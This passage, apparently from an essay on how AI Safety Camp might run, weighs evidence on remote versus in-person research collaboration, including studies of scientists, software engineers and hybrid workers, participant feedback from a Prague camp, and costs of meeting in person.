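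Scientists are less likely to help plan research when they work in remote teams. The researchers compared the same scientists' roles in local and remote teams, using 89,575 papers in journals that print a statement of each author's contribution. The chance that a scientist helped to conceive the research fell from 63 percent in local teams to 51 percent in remote ones, while the chance of performing experiments barely changed, from 42 to 43 percent.

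A seniority gap makes this worse in remote teams. In local teams, two authors had about a 34 percent chance of conceiving the research together, whatever the gap in their citations. In remote teams, the chance was 33 percent for authors with equal citations but 23 percent when one had ten thousand times as many as the other. SPAR mentees are exposed to this problem because they usually work remotely on a question the mentor already has. AISC's leads and members are nearly equal in seniority, so they are closer to the 33 percent case, which is an argument for the camp's format.

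The figures are still correlations. A scientist may join a distant team because it needs someone for a particular technical job, in which case the job explains the distance. Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023) quotes the sociologist Erin Leahey explaining that data analysis may suit remote work because a team can divide it into small tasks and hand them out. But members of an AISC team that divides its work this way may learn how to do a task without learning why anyone chose it.

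A second study, which shares an author with the first, casts doubt on whether the penalty still exists. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) followed teams whose authors stayed the same as they went from one institution to several. On average, a team became about 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive research, from a base of roughly 10 percent. But the effect faded in the 2010s and then turned positive, which the paper attributes to better tools such as video calls and shared documents. Distance also mattered less where broadband was good.

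Lin and colleagues found a penalty in every period, so the two studies disagree about the decade closest to AISC's online editions. Chen and colleagues compared each team with its own past, which controls for many differences between teams, but they counted two universities in the same city as distant. Neither result is strong evidence that a team meeting on Zoom in 2026 will have worse ideas.

In a newer study, *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) examined 1.6 million preprints. They found that coauthors became much more spread out after 2020, while the citations a typical preprint received in its first year began to fall. They suspect that citations fell because scientists had fewer unplanned conversations. But this doesn't settle whether online collaboration is worse, because the fall is an average over all preprints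 unrelated to COVID-19, including those by coauthors who work in the same place, and much else changed in 2020.

### Learning from the others

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) is the most relevant study for a program that exists mainly to teach. It examines software engineers at a large online retailer, where colleagues must review each other's code. Some teams sat together, and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Before the pandemic, engineers on the teams that sat together received 1.92 more comments on each program they wrote than those on split teams. After everyone began working from home, the gap shrank to 0.57.

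The difference between those two gaps, 1.35 comments, is an estimate of how much sitting together added, because any other differences between the teams should have lasted after the closure. Comparing each engineer with their own earlier record raises the estimate to 1.47 comments, or 18.3 percent. Comments from people outside the team did not change in this way, so differences in the teams' work are a less likely explanation. The lost comments were disproportionately useful, and engineers who sat apart asked fewer follow-up questions.

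New and young engineers lost the most, while those who were neither had no measurable loss, which fits Charlie Steiner's impression that the knowledgeable participants in AISC's early editions needed little supervision. When the firm later told staff to return to the office three days a week, engineers whose teammates were in the same place became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug. Such bugs normally appeared in 3.5 percent of programs.

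Senior engineers wrote less code themselves when they sat near their teams. A SPAR mentor with four hours a week may be willing to supervise remotely because nobody can interrupt them in person. Moving a program like SPAR into one building might improve the teaching but reduce the number of people willing to teach.

These engineers were paid, full-time staff whose employer required reviews. Volunteers without that requirement could lose more feedback by working remotely, or they could make up for the loss with a weekly feedback meeting. AISC has no required reviews to measure.

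Studies of students suggest that confidence can grow online. Hess, Erickson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 227 undergraduates in 22 American summer research programs that went remote in 2020. Their average confidence in their research skills rose from 3.65 to 4.27 on a six-point scale over about nine weeks, much as earlier studies had found for in-person programs. As a group, they did not become significantly more likely to see themselves as scientists or to plan a research career, but many had started with high scores on both, which left little room to rise. Most had been accepted before the programs moved online, so the sample wasn't limited to people who like remote work. The study had no in-person comparison group.

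*Comparing undergraduate research experiences before, during, and after the COVID-19 quarantine* covers a four-week course held in person in 2019 (26 students), remotely in 2020 (33) and as a hybrid in 2021 (34). Scores for confidence, belonging and the relationship with mentors rose each time. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between formats.

AISC has reason to be careful because a member can finish an edition feeling more capable without having received the feedback that would have revealed a mistake.

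### Staying motivated and writing up

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran a randomized trial of hybrid work at the Chinese travel company Trip.com. The trial covered 1,612 employees for six months, according to HRM Asia's *For better employee retention, why hybrid work may offer the most value*. Some worked in the office five days a week, and others worked at home for two of the five. Stanford University (2024) reports that the hybrid group was just as productive and as likely to be promoted as the office group, and that resignations fell by 33 percent. They fell most among women, non-managers and people with long commutes.

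Nobody in this trial was fully remote, though people sometimes cite it in favour of remote work in general. The hybrid workers still spent three days a week with colleagues, far more than any AISC team does. The British Psychological Society's *Hybrid workers are more satisfied, quit less than onsite workers* also warns against generalising from a single digitally focused company. Volunteers, like employees, are probably less likely to leave an arrangement that fits the rest of their lives. That favours a part-time program for someone with a job, though volunteers can quit more easily than employees.

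None of these experiments directly tests how distance affects the write-up. Lin and colleagues found that the same scientists were less likely to help write the paper when remote (49 percent versus 60 percent). The senior engineers wrote more code when nobody sat near them. Together, these results suggest that distance helps the person drafting but makes it easier for everyone else to leave the work to them. An AISC lead who wants five people to understand the final report would have to assign them sections.

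### Living together, and mixed formats

The fullest account of living and working together at an AI safety program is the participant feedback AI Safety Camp compiled on the Prague camp. One participant called it among the most productive ten days of their life, and another remembered a team hugging when its program finally displayed its results. Several said they became more productive as the days went on.

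Other participants lost energy over time. People gave answers from two days to seven when asked when returns began to diminish, and one wanted to leave after a week. Bedrooms were too warm, several people slept badly, and a roommate screamed at night. One person's productivity collapsed after the first presentation because it felt as if the work was over. Another thought the setting might have been too relaxing for the team to work hard.

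Living together did not stop people from dropping out either. One participant kept seeing a teammate who had abandoned the project, because they were roommates. Another participant wrote that their team got on well but "did not criticize each other's work enough". Online teams may have the same problem, but this case shows that getting on well in person doesn't guarantee useful criticism.

Mixed formats are meant to combine the advantages of both. For AISC10, AI Safety Camp told leads that they could apply to spend all or part of the program at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, whose staff thought AISC participants were very likely to get in. Leads could favour applicants able to join them there. The camp warned that selecting for affinity with effective altruism, the movement the hotel serves, might mean losing some good applicants. It does not appear to have said whether any team moved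 in.

A lead who accepted the offer would have had to consider any teammates who stayed home. At the retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied, one remote teammate was enough to move a whole meeting online. Engineers in the same building gave each other 14.5 percent less feedback if even one teammate worked elsewhere. If four people moved to Blackpool and a fifth stayed in Bangalore, the four could therefore lose much of the benefit of moving, and the fifth would probably hear about decisions late.

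Bringing the whole team together for part of the program seems safer than having only some members together throughout. Teams can meet at the end, as AISC's founders planned, or at the beginning, as MARS teams do. Brucks and Levav's results support meeting at the beginning if a team still has ideas to generate. One Prague participant suspected that programming teams also benefit from doing the work itself side by side. A team might do better to meet in the tenth week if its main risk is that five separate pieces won't fit together.

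At the Las Palmas camp's rate of about €58 per person per day, a week together would cost a team of five roughly €2,000 before travel. That is a large addition to the roughly $4,670 per project in AISC12's basic budget. Meeting in person would also exclude from the team anyone who couldn't get a week's leave or a visa, unless the others agreed to meet without them.
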